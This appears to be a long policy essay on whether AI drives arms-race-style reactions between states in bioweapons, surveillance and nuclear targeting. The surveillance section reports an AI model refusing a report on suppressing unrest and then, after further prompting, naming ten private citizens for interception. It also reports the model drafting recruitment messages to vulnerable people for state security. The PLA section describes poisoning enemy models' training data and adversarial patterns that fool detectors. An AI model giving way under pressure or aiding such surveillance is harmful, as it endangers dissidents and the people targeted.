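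Both men could use the supposed American threat. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told doubters that the Americans had moved their weapons work into universities and private companies, a claim that was hard to disprove. Military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the generals get money. Zilinskas thinks the heads of military intelligence and the KGB must have known that the American program was over, but they didn't necessarily tell decision-makers. He lists six factors behind the decision: the existing program, a civilian industry that could serve as cover, the biologists' ambitions, the military's desire for Western technology, the likelihood of keeping the secret, and the General Staff's assessment of possible wars with the United States and China.

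Soviet biological weapons designers followed American technical work closely. Nearly every line of their research after 1972 had a precedent in the American program before 1969, and they copied designs for small bombs that the Pentagon had carelessly published. They also read intentions into American publications. In 1970 a US Army journal ran an article on weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. Such an article in the Soviet Union would have meant official approval, so Soviet officers probably assumed the same of this one. Foreign analysts could make the same mistake today about an American paper on AI and viruses.

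The evidence suggests that belief in a hidden American germ weapons program was mainly an argument that interested people used to win over doubters, and only secondarily a cause of the Soviet program. If the Soviets had been motivated mainly by fear of an American germ attack, one would expect them to have built a weapon that could hit back. Their weapons could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and they were secret, so they couldn't deter anyone. Many of the scientists thought the target was China. Leitenberg also names NATO forces in Europe, and he and Zilinskas say that the program's purpose remains unresolved.

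After a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989, the American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to close his country's biological weapons program rather than restart their own, so the action-reaction cycle lacked a matching response. They pressed him as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed, but under Vladimir Putin the official position became that it never had. Three military laboratories remain closed to outsiders, so other governments have to guess what happens there.

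### What AI adds to biological capabilities

The most advanced peaceful example is rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that the company Insilico Medicine found with AI. On September 9, 2026, the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage of testing before a company seeks approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. A rival state may fear the general ability to design substances that change how the body works, even though it has no reason to fear a lung drug.

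Making a dangerous germ also takes hands-on laboratory skill, which a model can describe but not supply. Tests of a model's knowledge don't measure whether it can help someone acquire that skill. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

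This is better evidence than any quiz, but a trial of this size could miss a sizable effect. For example, if 8 of 76 people succeeded without AI and 15 of 77 succeeded with it, the success rate would nearly double, yet the difference would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. The models of late 2026 are also much more capable than the ones in the trial. The volunteers were beginners, whereas a state program employs experts who already know how to grow a virus. Whether AI helps such experts attempt something new is a separate question that matters more for rivalry between states.

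Anthropic's two risk thresholds roughly follow this division. The lower one covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the higher one covers novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published in September, the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

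A government in Beijing or Moscow sees these as an American company's judgments about its own product. The company's safeguards reassure that government only if it believes that American military laboratories don't have a version without them. It can't check this, and the US government knows just as little about how Chinese military laboratories use Chinese models.

### Accusations between governments

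The State Department (2025) publishes a yearly report on compliance with arms control agreements, with chapters on biological work in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. According to The Washington Times (2025), the April 2025 edition said that China's military had continued research on germs and toxins with potential military applications and was using AI in that research. The department also complained, as it had the previous year, that Beijing had failed to disclose information.

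This official statement links AI directly to suspicion about a rival's biological research. The accusation is weak, though, because "potential military applications" describes almost any work on infectious disease in an army laboratory, including American ones. Since AI is now common in biology, its use is little evidence of whether the research is meant for attack.

Russia's accusations against the United States, which center on laboratories in Ukraine that received American funding, are cruder and have little to do with AI. *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (Leitenberg, 2021) traced the current campaign to 1998 and found that most of the accused facilities had once belonged to the Soviet weapons program. American money had helped turn them into public-health laboratories. Leitenberg considers the allegations false and has little doubt that the Russian government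 knows it.

In June 2026 the accusations gained support from the US government. *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (ODNI, 2026), a press release from Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, announced evidence of American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine, and said that powerful people had covered up their existence. The biodefense newsletter Pandora Report (2026) wrote that Gabbard was echoing Russian disinformation, and the fact-checker Raymond (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*.

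Within a week of the release, the Russian Defense Ministry cited the declassified U.S. documents as further evidence that Ukraine had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. It pointed to a map of laboratories whose studies involved plague, anthrax and Ebola, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). Such a map shows which diseases the laboratories studied, and a public-health laboratory may study them to diagnose them. In October a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that components of biological weapons may have been developed in Ukraine with the Pentagon's support, according to Life.ru's *МИД России потребовал от США объяснить деятельность биолабораторий на Украине* (2026).

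China's part in this exchange was smaller. Xinhua, its state news agency, relayed the Russian statement to foreign readers without quoting anyone who disputes it, which is considerably weaker than an accusation by Beijing.

Governments can make accusations they know are false, so the number of accusations is a poor measure of how much they suspect each other. The Soviet Union began accusing the United States of germ warfare in 1949, and Leitenberg calls all of those charges fabricated. But a false charge can frighten people who don't know it is false, as the KGB's briefings probably did. Efforts to reduce the danger can also feed suspicion. In the Ukrainian case, the United States paid to convert weapons sites, and Russia now presents the payments as evidence of a weapons program.

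### The race in biotechnology

States are also competing over biotechnology as an industry, and they openly name each other as rivals. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology to study what the field means for national security. Its April 2025 report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, has a section headed "The United States Must Win the Biotechnology Race" and recommends a national office to coordinate biotechnology policy. According to the National Law Review, the commission held more than 1,800 consultations and wants the United States both to move ahead of China and to slow it down, which correspond to copying and blocking a rival in the sonar example.

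CSIS's *Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report* explains the commission's argument that China had made biotechnology a strategic priority for 20 years, and that the United States had to act within three years or might never recover its position. The commission was clearly citing a rival's progress as a reason to act. But China's 20-year effort suggests that it was pursuing a long-term plan, not responding to recent American moves in AI. Both countries want new medicines and a share of a growing industry, and each would probably invest in the field even if the other didn't exist.

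American policy then moved partly in the opposite direction. The commission finished its report in 2024, but by the time it was published, the Trump administration had frozen billions of dollars in biomedical research funding to elite universities, made deep cuts to the government's own medical research institutes and pushed out a quarter of the staff of the agency that approves drugs, according to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025). A government reacting mainly to China's biotechnology probably would not have begun with these cuts. The report is evidence that some American officials want a reaction, but it does not show that one took place.

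Like Ovchinnikov, the commission cited a foreign rival as a reason to fund biology. The commission argued publicly for lawful work, and it may well be right about China. But a foreign analyst who reads that the United States must win a race in a dual-use field could conclude that Washington has military aims, just as Soviet officers misread the army journal.

AI in biotechnology could plausibly drive an action-reaction cycle between states, because whether work violates the Biological Weapons Convention depends on its purpose, which nobody can inspect and AI makes no easier to see. The public evidence for such a cycle consists of a State Department warning about China's military, a commission's call for a race, and many accusations that predate AI. None of it shows a state changing its biological research because of a rival's AI.

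Secrecy makes the public record less reliable for biological weapons programs than for hacking, where victims and security companies regularly discover attacks. The expanded Soviet biological weapons program ran for about 17 years before a defector gave Western governments a detailed account of it. If a state had begun a secret program in 2025 because it feared a rival's AI, outsiders would probably not know about it yet.

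## How does AI surveillance provoke countermeasures?

Governments spend heavily on surveillance to learn what rivals are doing without waiting for a defector to tell them. They watch their own populations, spy on people and governments abroad, and track each other's armed forces. Their agencies have long collected more material than staff could review. AI models can now sort photographs, transcribe calls and translate messages that used to pile up.

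Surveillance has to run all the time because an agency may never recover what it misses, such as a deleted message or a submarine leaving port, and because analysts can only notice something unusual if they know what is normal. Whether a rival responds depends on what the state is watching. A rival has little reason to respond to cameras that pick out protesters in the state's own capital, but it has more reason to respond to a satellite network that can track its missile launchers, which might leave it unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

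### Watching a state's own population

Much of the public evidence concerns China. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a review of 346,298 procurement records from Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, an American research group. The records include terms such as "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". They show what officials wanted, but they don't show whether it worked. Sellers' claims deserve even more doubt. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that firms at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 said their cameras could measure suspects' vital signs and even their core motivation.

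Language models have given surveillance systems the ability to read text. Anthropic found a city's cyber police unit using Claude to monitor public sentiment, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. In a linked case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest but, after further prompting, wrote guidance that named ten private citizens to intercept, interrogate or closely monitor. AI also does much of China's online censorship, according to Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) in *The party's AI*. But after reviewing more than 100 job advertisements for censors, they concluded that companies still need people for the cultural and political judgment that the software lacks.

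China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a Chinese patent for a system that warns the police of an incident as it starts to develop. If the system misses one, it reviews the recordings to improve its detection. Such a system learns only while it is running, which is another reason to use it continuously.

In the United States, some of the clearest examples concern immigration. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help officials choose whom to deport and track who has left the country. That spring, officials also told reporters that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas.

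Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, but Western companies sell surveillance systems too. Tatlow and Feng write that in 2021 and 2023 a subsidiary of the French company Thales earned over $10 million from the Hong Kong police for systems that identify people by their fingerprints and palms. A government may no longer need a large vendor. In Mali, a single consultant for the national security authorities used Claude to design a system that could intercept communications on every mobile network in the country. Anthropic banned the account, but the government deployed the system with other models, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026).

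These governments seem to want AI surveillance mainly for internal control, not because rivals have it. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei, 2026) describes it as a way for the Chinese Communist Party to manage threats to its rule. President Xi has centralized authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy that carries it out, and AI offers a way around that fragmentation. The Chinese government is also paying for models that monitor the Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean languages, because companies had little commercial reason to build them. It would be unlikely to fund such models just to keep up with the United States.

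*AI-tocracy* (2023), a statistical study by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their areas. A government copying a foreign rival would have no reason to time its purchases that way.

Domestic surveillance still involves foreign rivals in two ways. First, China's leaders see foreign influence behind dissent. Cowhig (2026) reports in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* that the Ministry of State Security warns that cheap, persuasive machine-written text could endanger the party's rule, and that AI is a tool for espionage against China. Second, domestic surveillance builds up China's AI industry. CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China* describes a feedback loop in which state surveillance and facial-recognition companies strengthen each other. In the extended version of Richardson's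 equations, this raises C, the civilian AI capability that a rival partly fears as military. A police contract in Xinjiang could therefore add slightly to American worries about Chinese AI, though neither government intended it.

### Spying on people abroad

AI lets a small office spy on people whose language none of its staff speak. Anthropic describes an operator, probably a contractor for Chinese state security, who tried to recruit informants to report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The operator collected messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and had Claude look for people who were under financial stress or separated from their families. Claude drafted messages to them in Syrian dialect and translated their replies as they arrived, although it declined some of the most severe requests.

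One unit in Iran used Claude to go through several hundred thousand social media posts, then picked 39 opposition accounts to watch. At ten seconds per post, an analyst would need almost 14 forty-hour weeks to read 200,000 of them, and many would be out of date by then.

Much of this surveillance extends a state's domestic control to people abroad. One Chinese state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents overseas and asked Claude for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Beijing may worry about the marchers for domestic reasons, but Canada can reasonably treat such scouting on its territory as a hostile act.

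AI companies can ban the spies, as they ban hackers, but Axios reports that Anthropic has seen some of them move to open-source models. Another response is to break into the surveillance system. The Russian-speaking hackers who automated their evasion of security software also found flaws in camera streaming services that gave them access to victims' live cameras. They also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government. Mei warns that China's use of AI in policing may create new vulnerabilities even as it tries to remove old ones. A foreign intelligence service would obviously want a database that combines everything the police know about a population.

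### Why nuclear weapons need to hide

A nuclear arsenal deters attack only if enough of it would survive to retaliate. Strategists use the term "counterforce" for an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. States guard against it by hardening their missile silos with concrete and steel, by hiding weapons on submarines and trucks, and by having more weapons than an attacker could destroy.

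The American political scientists Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is undermining these protections. According to their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. One warhead fired at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 standing in 1985 and about 20 in 2017. Firing a second warhead at each silo in 2017 would have left about 2, provided that one warhead's failure didn't make the next more likely to fail.

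If silos are this vulnerable, retaliation depends more on weapons that the attacker can't find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then, states have gained drones, ground sensors and better radar satellites, which can image the ground through cloud and in darkness. The remaining difficulty is examining the data before the target moves. If a satellite photographs a launcher that drives at 40 kilometers an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within about 300 square kilometers after 15 minutes, and within about 5,000 square kilometers after an hour. Software that examines each image in seconds therefore helps a great deal, but only if new images keep coming.

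Armed forces already buy such software for everyday work. Poland's military has contracted the Polish company SATIM to supply automated analysis of radar satellite images, as Adamowski (2026) reports in *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery*. Watching for tanks on a border requires much the same tools as finding nuclear launchers.

Lieber and Press argue that because of this overlap, rivals will feel threatened whatever the United States decides about nuclear strategy, since it will improve its sensors and precision weapons for conventional war anyway. They conclude that restraint would gain it little, and that it should develop its counterforce abilities and avoid cutting its arsenal. The premise is persuasive and illustrates well the security dilemma that arises when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. The conclusion is less persuasive, because some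 activities, such as following another state's missile submarines in peacetime, threaten that state's ability to retaliate much more directly than general improvements in sensing do. A state could give up those activities and still make the general improvements.

### What a threatened state can do

A state that fears for its hidden weapons can build more of them. If it has 20 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, there is a 36 percent chance that none survives. With 40 launchers, the chance falls to 13 percent. This assumes that the attacker's failures are independent, which may be too pessimistic, because one good hiding place might protect many launchers, or too optimistic, because one breakthrough in sensing might expose them all.

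The rival will see the additional launchers and may build more weapons in turn. It will also have to guess why the launchers were built. Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026), in *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, use satellite images to show a sprawling network of new military sites. More launch sites would make sense for a government worried about a disarming strike or for one that wanted a stronger nuclear force for other reasons, and a photograph can't show which reason applies.

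States can also move their weapons more often. The blogger pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime. A surprise attacker would know where to find those launchers, as well as any submarines in port. Sending more of both out protects them, but it costs money and wears out crews and machinery. If a state waits for a crisis to disperse its launchers, its rival may think it is preparing to attack.

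Tunnels and decoys are less provocative because they can't be used to attack, and pimpale expects defenders to build them relatively quickly. The most dangerous option is to launch earlier. Under a policy called launch on warning, a state fires its missiles when its sensors detect an attack, before anything lands. Missiles fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, by pimpale's estimate, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and give the order. A government that wanted to launch in time would have to drop some of its checks, which could raise the risk of accidental nuclear war because sensors have given false alarms before.

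### How the PLA prepares to fool AI

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has thought hard about how to deceive an enemy's AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an exercise in the Gobi Desert in which the Red force's commander filled the range with decoy guns and with equipment that imitated the signals of real units. The Blue force's AI-assisted targeting chose the decoys. Blue seemed to have destroyed Red's artillery, but it had revealed its own positions by firing, and it had lost more than half of its firing units by the time the exercise stopped.

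The PLA evidently expects its opponents to use deception too. In August 2023, a PLA Air Force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, so that pilots had to learn to tell them apart. A 2024 Chinese study addresses the same problem for underwater drones, which must ignore acoustic decoys when they attack a ship.

The PLA's official newspaper described three kinds of target in May 2025:

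- **Data.** Troops can change how a vehicle looks to cameras, radar and heat sensors, or slip false examples into the material from which an enemy's model learns.
- **Algorithms.** Specially designed inputs can exploit a model's weak points. Andrew Du and colleagues showed in 2022 that printed patterns on or around a car could hide it from software that searches aerial images for vehicles.
- **Computing power.** An attacker can bomb or hack data centers, or flood sensors with so much noise that the computers waste their capacity on it.

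Chinese companies sell equipment for some of this, including inflatable full-size copies of radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts.

Decoys alone are poor evidence that China is reacting to AI, because armies already used inflatable tanks in the Second World War. Corrupting the data that models learn from is better evidence, since it would be pointless against an opponent without such models. So the PLA is at least planning a response to other states' military AI. But the evidence comes largely from exercises, newspaper articles and sales brochures. An exercise won with clever tricks is also good publicity, and it doesn't show how well those tricks would work against American sensors.

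In the next step of the cycle, the United States would change its own practices in response. Defense One recommends that US forces test their models against deception and use decoys in every major exercise. It also lists American research programs on fooling and protecting AI that were already under way, which suggests that the United States would have worked on the problem without the PLA's example. Many PLA decision-makers are also starting to recognize that AI in their own systems could give adversaries new weaknesses to exploit, according to Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*.

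### How far detection falls short

Nobody has shown in public that AI can reliably find nuclear submarines or dispersed launchers. A Belfer Center publication argues that hiding is harder than ever but acknowledges that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge".

The ocean is the largest obstacle to tracking submarines. Light and radio waves don't travel far through seawater, so navies mostly listen for them. If a sensor can detect a quiet submarine 10 kilometers away, covering a patrol area of 5 million square kilometers would take about 16,000 sensors. AI can't recover sounds that never reach a sensor, but if it could double the range by picking out fainter sounds, about 4,000 sensors would be enough. That would still be a huge network to build and maintain in secret.

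On land, the problem is false alarms. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among a million other large vehicles. A detector that recognizes 95 percent of the launchers and mistakes 1 in 1,000 of the other vehicles for launchers would flag 95 launchers and about 1,000 other vehicles. Combining several types of sensor would prevent many of these mistakes, but good decoys would cause some new ones. Developers also have few images of a rival's real launchers to train on, and none that show how the rival would hide them in a war. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) warns against believing that AI understands the world as people do.

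A disarming first strike would have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons, because missile defenses could not reliably stop the rest. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of success, according to Pimpale. If ten enemy warheads survived a first strike and the United States fired four interceptors at each, it would still have a one in three chance of losing at least one city. These figures give reason to doubt that any government could be confident in a disarming strike today. Pimpale thinks AI could eventually make satellites and interceptors cheap enough to change this, but sets that scenario in the 2030s and calls the analysis qualitative.

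These limits are less reassuring to the state being watched. A defender has reason to act as soon as it can't rule out that an attacker's sensors will work, whereas the attacker has to be nearly certain that they will. The defender can't inspect its rival's software, and a rival that had learned to track submarines would keep that secret. States may therefore build more missiles or adopt quicker launch procedures in response to a capability that their rivals don't have.

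### When surveillance calms a rival

Better surveillance can also remove unfounded fears. In the early 1960s, satellites showed that the United States had overestimated how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had. President Johnson said in 1967 that the United States had been "harboring fears we didn't need to harbor" and building things it didn't need to build.

Satellites made arms control practical because each side could check on the other without sending inspectors. Constellations of satellites can now observe the Earth almost continuously, which helps with arms control and nonproliferation, but they produce too much data to process easily. AI could search the images for new silos or unusual activity at a weapons plant, and a government that trusted the results would have less reason to assume the worst about its rivals.

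Using surveillance to verify arms agreements conflicts with some of the defenses against a first strike. Decoys that keep a rival from targeting a state's launchers also keep it from counting them. The American-Soviet agreements of 1972 banned deliberate concealment that interfered with verification, but still allowed submarines to hide at sea. The START treaty of 1991 let each side ask the other to display its road-mobile launchers in the open so satellites could count them, and the launchers could then move away again.

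Such arrangements work because counting weapons takes only a few good pictures a year, while attacking them requires location information that is no more than minutes old. A satellite network that passes overhead a few times a day is enough for counting weapons but not for targeting them. As states launch more satellites and use AI to analyze the images immediately, a rival will find it harder to believe that those states are only counting its weapons.

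## Are the United States and China reacting to each other's military AI?

The United States and China both have large armed forces, leading AI companies and governments that want a bigger AI industry. Each would probably adopt military AI even if the other did not. Such parallel modernization can look just like a cycle of action and reaction, so showing that the two countries are reacting to each other requires evidence that parallel modernization would not produce.

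A state may be reacting to its rival if its programs follow soon after the rival's, or if its officers and officials cite the rival's programs when they explain their own. The evidence is stronger if the state closely copies a rival's program or builds something that is useful only against that rival. The best evidence would be a state that changes course when its rival does, for example by cutting a program after the rival cancels the one it was meant to match.

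The timing of military AI projects is weak evidence that the two countries are reacting to each other, because both armies are responding to the same inventions. Chatbots became popular in late 2022, so both armies would probably have started asking for language models in 2023 even if neither was watching the other. It would be much stronger evidence if one country held back its military AI and the other then changed course, but neither has held back for long enough to see what the other would do.

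### Chinese writing about American programs

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* provides the best evidence on timing and explicit references. It covers all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database that have both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the writers were military officers, defense engineers, policy analysts or academics.

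Chinese strategists showed little interest in military AI until 2015. In late 2014 the US Secretary of Defense, Chuck Hagel, had announced the Third Offset, a strategy for keeping America's military lead through new technology. Many Chinese strategists took it as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, and the White House published two reports on AI. In July 2017 China announced a national AI plan whose goals included integrating AI into national defense. Some foreign analysts found the plan so similar to the American reports that they accused China of carrying out America's strategy.

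Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and its name appears more often than the names of all other countries combined. Wang Li, who worked for the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the Americans had released the Third Offset strategy to widen their lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University co-wrote the most cited article in the collection, on AlphaGo's military potential. He argued elsewhere that an army can catch up in machinery by buying new equipment and in networks by working at it for long enough, but that it may never catch up in AI because "war may not give you time".

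These references to a rival are explicit, and their timing fits a reaction. But AlphaGo was a civilian program that played a board game, so Hu's alarm is an example of the fear of a rival's civilian AI, which the extended version of Richardson's equations represents with the share s. The United States also leads the field and publishes extensively about its plans, so an army that only wanted to modernize would study it too. The study found both anxiety about the Americans and admiration for them.

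The writers also had reasons to sound alarmed. Wang's employer makes defense electronics, and writers who use "intelligent" and "military" in a title tend to be enthusiasts. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, two of the few skeptics, warned in 2022 that adopting AI hastily would bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA. Some Chinese AI initiatives also began before 2016, so the American reports can't have prompted all of them.

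Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-affiliated publications, covering January 2024 to July 2025. President Xi wants a world-class military by mid-century, and adopting AI is the last of three steps towards it, after modern machinery and digital networks. This schedule partly determines how fast China adopts military AI, regardless of what the United States does. But the PLA also measures its success against the American military, since its most ambitious goal is to match or surpass it.

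Some PLA authors describe a security dilemma. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology warned that AI weapons could start an arms race, because a "hegemonic country" (evidently the United States) would be more willing to intervene abroad if it could send machines instead of soldiers. When Google loosened its restrictions on military uses of its AI, an official PLA social media account warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". The PLA was also pursuing military AI at the time, so the warning was probably at least partly propaganda.

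Wang and colleagues also find much that looks like parallel modernization. The PLA's priorities do not differ markedly from those of other armed forces. Its units use AI to run warehouses, and its researchers want to predict when equipment will break down. The PLA has also long worried about its officers, whom it calls weak in five respects, including judging a situation and making decisions without orders from above. It hopes software will help with this problem, which it would have against any opponent.

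Much of the writing concerns the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Two authors from an air defense brigade imagine a system that publishes a list of targets and lets software assign each one to a suitable weapon, much as a delivery app assigns orders to drivers. Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications discussed faster targeting and cooperating drones only as concepts, and they found no evidence that units were using either. But Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that researchers were testing software that lets one person control more than 200 drones. An American planner who responds to this writing is therefore responding mostly to capabilities the PLA hopes to have.

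### What the PLA asks companies to build

Procurement documents are better evidence than articles because they describe what a buyer intends to pay for. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (public invitations to bid) that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. All three researchers work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

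They found that the PLA's requests emphasized countering American advantages, especially at sea and in space. American submarines tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones, and the PLA asked for software to recognize underwater targets by their sound and to map small ones in three dimensions. It also wanted to predict temperature layers in the ocean, which affect how well sonar works. For space, it requested tools to calculate satellites' orbits and interfere with their communications.

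This emphasis fits preparation for a war with the United States better than general modernization. But Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by purpose, because many were too vague or served several purposes. Ocean data is also useful for fishing and weather forecasts, and in some of the space requests the Chinese word for "target" may just mean an object to observe.

A more basic problem is that submarines and satellites are not AI, and China would want to find American submarines even if the US Navy had no AI. The requests show the PLA using AI in an older military rivalry, which is different from reacting to American AI. The PLA's plans to corrupt enemy models' training data are better evidence of such a reaction.

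*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by the same researchers, compares the requests with American programs. The PLA asked for large numbers of small, cheap drones, much as the Pentagon's Replicator Initiative aimed to field thousands of cheap, expendable ones. Other requests looked "strikingly similar" to an American project to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of every military service. The researchers think some of these parallels could lock the two countries into a rapid cycle of technological change.

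It's unclear whether either country is copying the other. The Pentagon announced its Replicator drone program in 2023 as a counter to China, according to Defense One, and China was already a leading producer of cheap drones. Both armed forces were also watching the war in Ukraine, where such drones had become important. The PLA, for example, requested software to translate Ukrainian. The two countries may have developed similar programs by studying the same war.

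Differences between the two countries' projects suggest that the PLA is not just copying the United States. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul write that American decision-making projects concentrate on planning and managing forces. The PLA wants systems for that too, as well as systems to follow international news, predict social unrest and influence what foreign populations think. Many of its requests concern its own bases and possibly its people, including requests for cameras that recognize faces at the gate and software that finds signs of gambling on a phone.

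Most of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none is for a major weapons system. They look like experiments, and Probasco and colleagues can't tell which ones worked or reached military units. An earlier CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined 2,857 contract awards, which show what the PLA agreed to buy as well as what it wanted. According to Probasco and colleagues' summary, the study found that the range of suppliers had widened. The PLA has been turning to commercial firms because the big state-owned defense companies struggled to develop the technology. The awards are firmer evidence than the requests that the PLA is spending money, but knowing who the suppliers are does little to show whether fear of the United States was the reason.

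### China in the Pentagon's AI strategy

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's AI strategy in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Hegseth ordered the whole department to become "AI-first" and to treat military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend.

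In his memo, Hegseth uses the phrase "AI arms race" once, in a paragraph about building systems from replaceable parts. He writes that the pace of commercial innovation in America's private sector fuels the race. He refers to "adversaries" but never names China, though the memo is often quoted as proof of an arms race with China.

Two of the memo's seven leading projects address opponents that have AI. Swarm Forge is meant to discover ways of fighting "with and against" AI-enabled capabilities, and Ender's Foundry to improve simulations so that American forces stay ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries". Other projects would make sense even without a rival. One gives the department's three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models, and another develops AI agents for its internal work.

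Hegseth also wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. This ties the Pentagon's pace to the release schedules of American AI companies. The target would stay the same whether the PLA abandoned AI or doubled its efforts.

Other American statements are more explicit. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) lists China's "unprecedented military buildup" among the main threats to the country. Asianet Newsable reported that Hegseth, presenting the AI strategy, said America's adversaries were "running a wartime arms race". In 2018 Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense, said there might be an AI arms race but the United States was not in it yet.

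Such statements are easy to make and often serve a domestic purpose. Lawfare notes that politicians frequently cite a race with China as a reason to regulate American AI companies lightly, as Senator Ted Cruz did in 2025.

Replicator is better evidence, since the Pentagon created it specifically to offset a Chinese advantage. Congress criticized the program, its budget was never secure, and in late 2025 the Pentagon folded it into a new organization, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The PLA requests in CSET's February report end in 2024, a year too early to show whether China slowed down in response to these troubles.

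The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic is hard to explain as a reaction to China. Hegseth's memo calls for AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in early 2026 Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk. The label was meant to end Anthropic's work for the government, though the NSA later received Mythos. If the Pentagon cared only about staying ahead of China, it probably would not have tried to cut itself off from one of the world's leading AI developers. Hegseth might reply that depending on a supplier that can refuse a mission would weaken the United States in a race with China.

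### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He quotes the political scientist Heather Roff, who thinks the phrase "arms race" "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Part of their case is that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, more like the combustion engine than a missile. Scharre expects its largest long-term benefits to come from civilian uses.

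Scharre uses a definition of an arms race that Michael D. Wallace published in 1979. Two or more states increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of competition between their armed forces and not because of domestic pressures. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign policies. Wallace considered spending growth of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation normal, and wrote that in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. A budget growing at 4.5 percent a year doubles in about 16 years, while one growing at 20 percent doubles in less than four.

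Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about capabilities and foreign policy, but not the one about spending. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

American spending on AI has since grown very quickly. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a Brookings Institution report by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), counts federal contracts whose descriptions mention AI. It compares three periods of very different lengths, so the last column of the table gives yearly averages.

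| Period in which contracts began | Years | Money committed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 5.3 | $261 million | $50 million |
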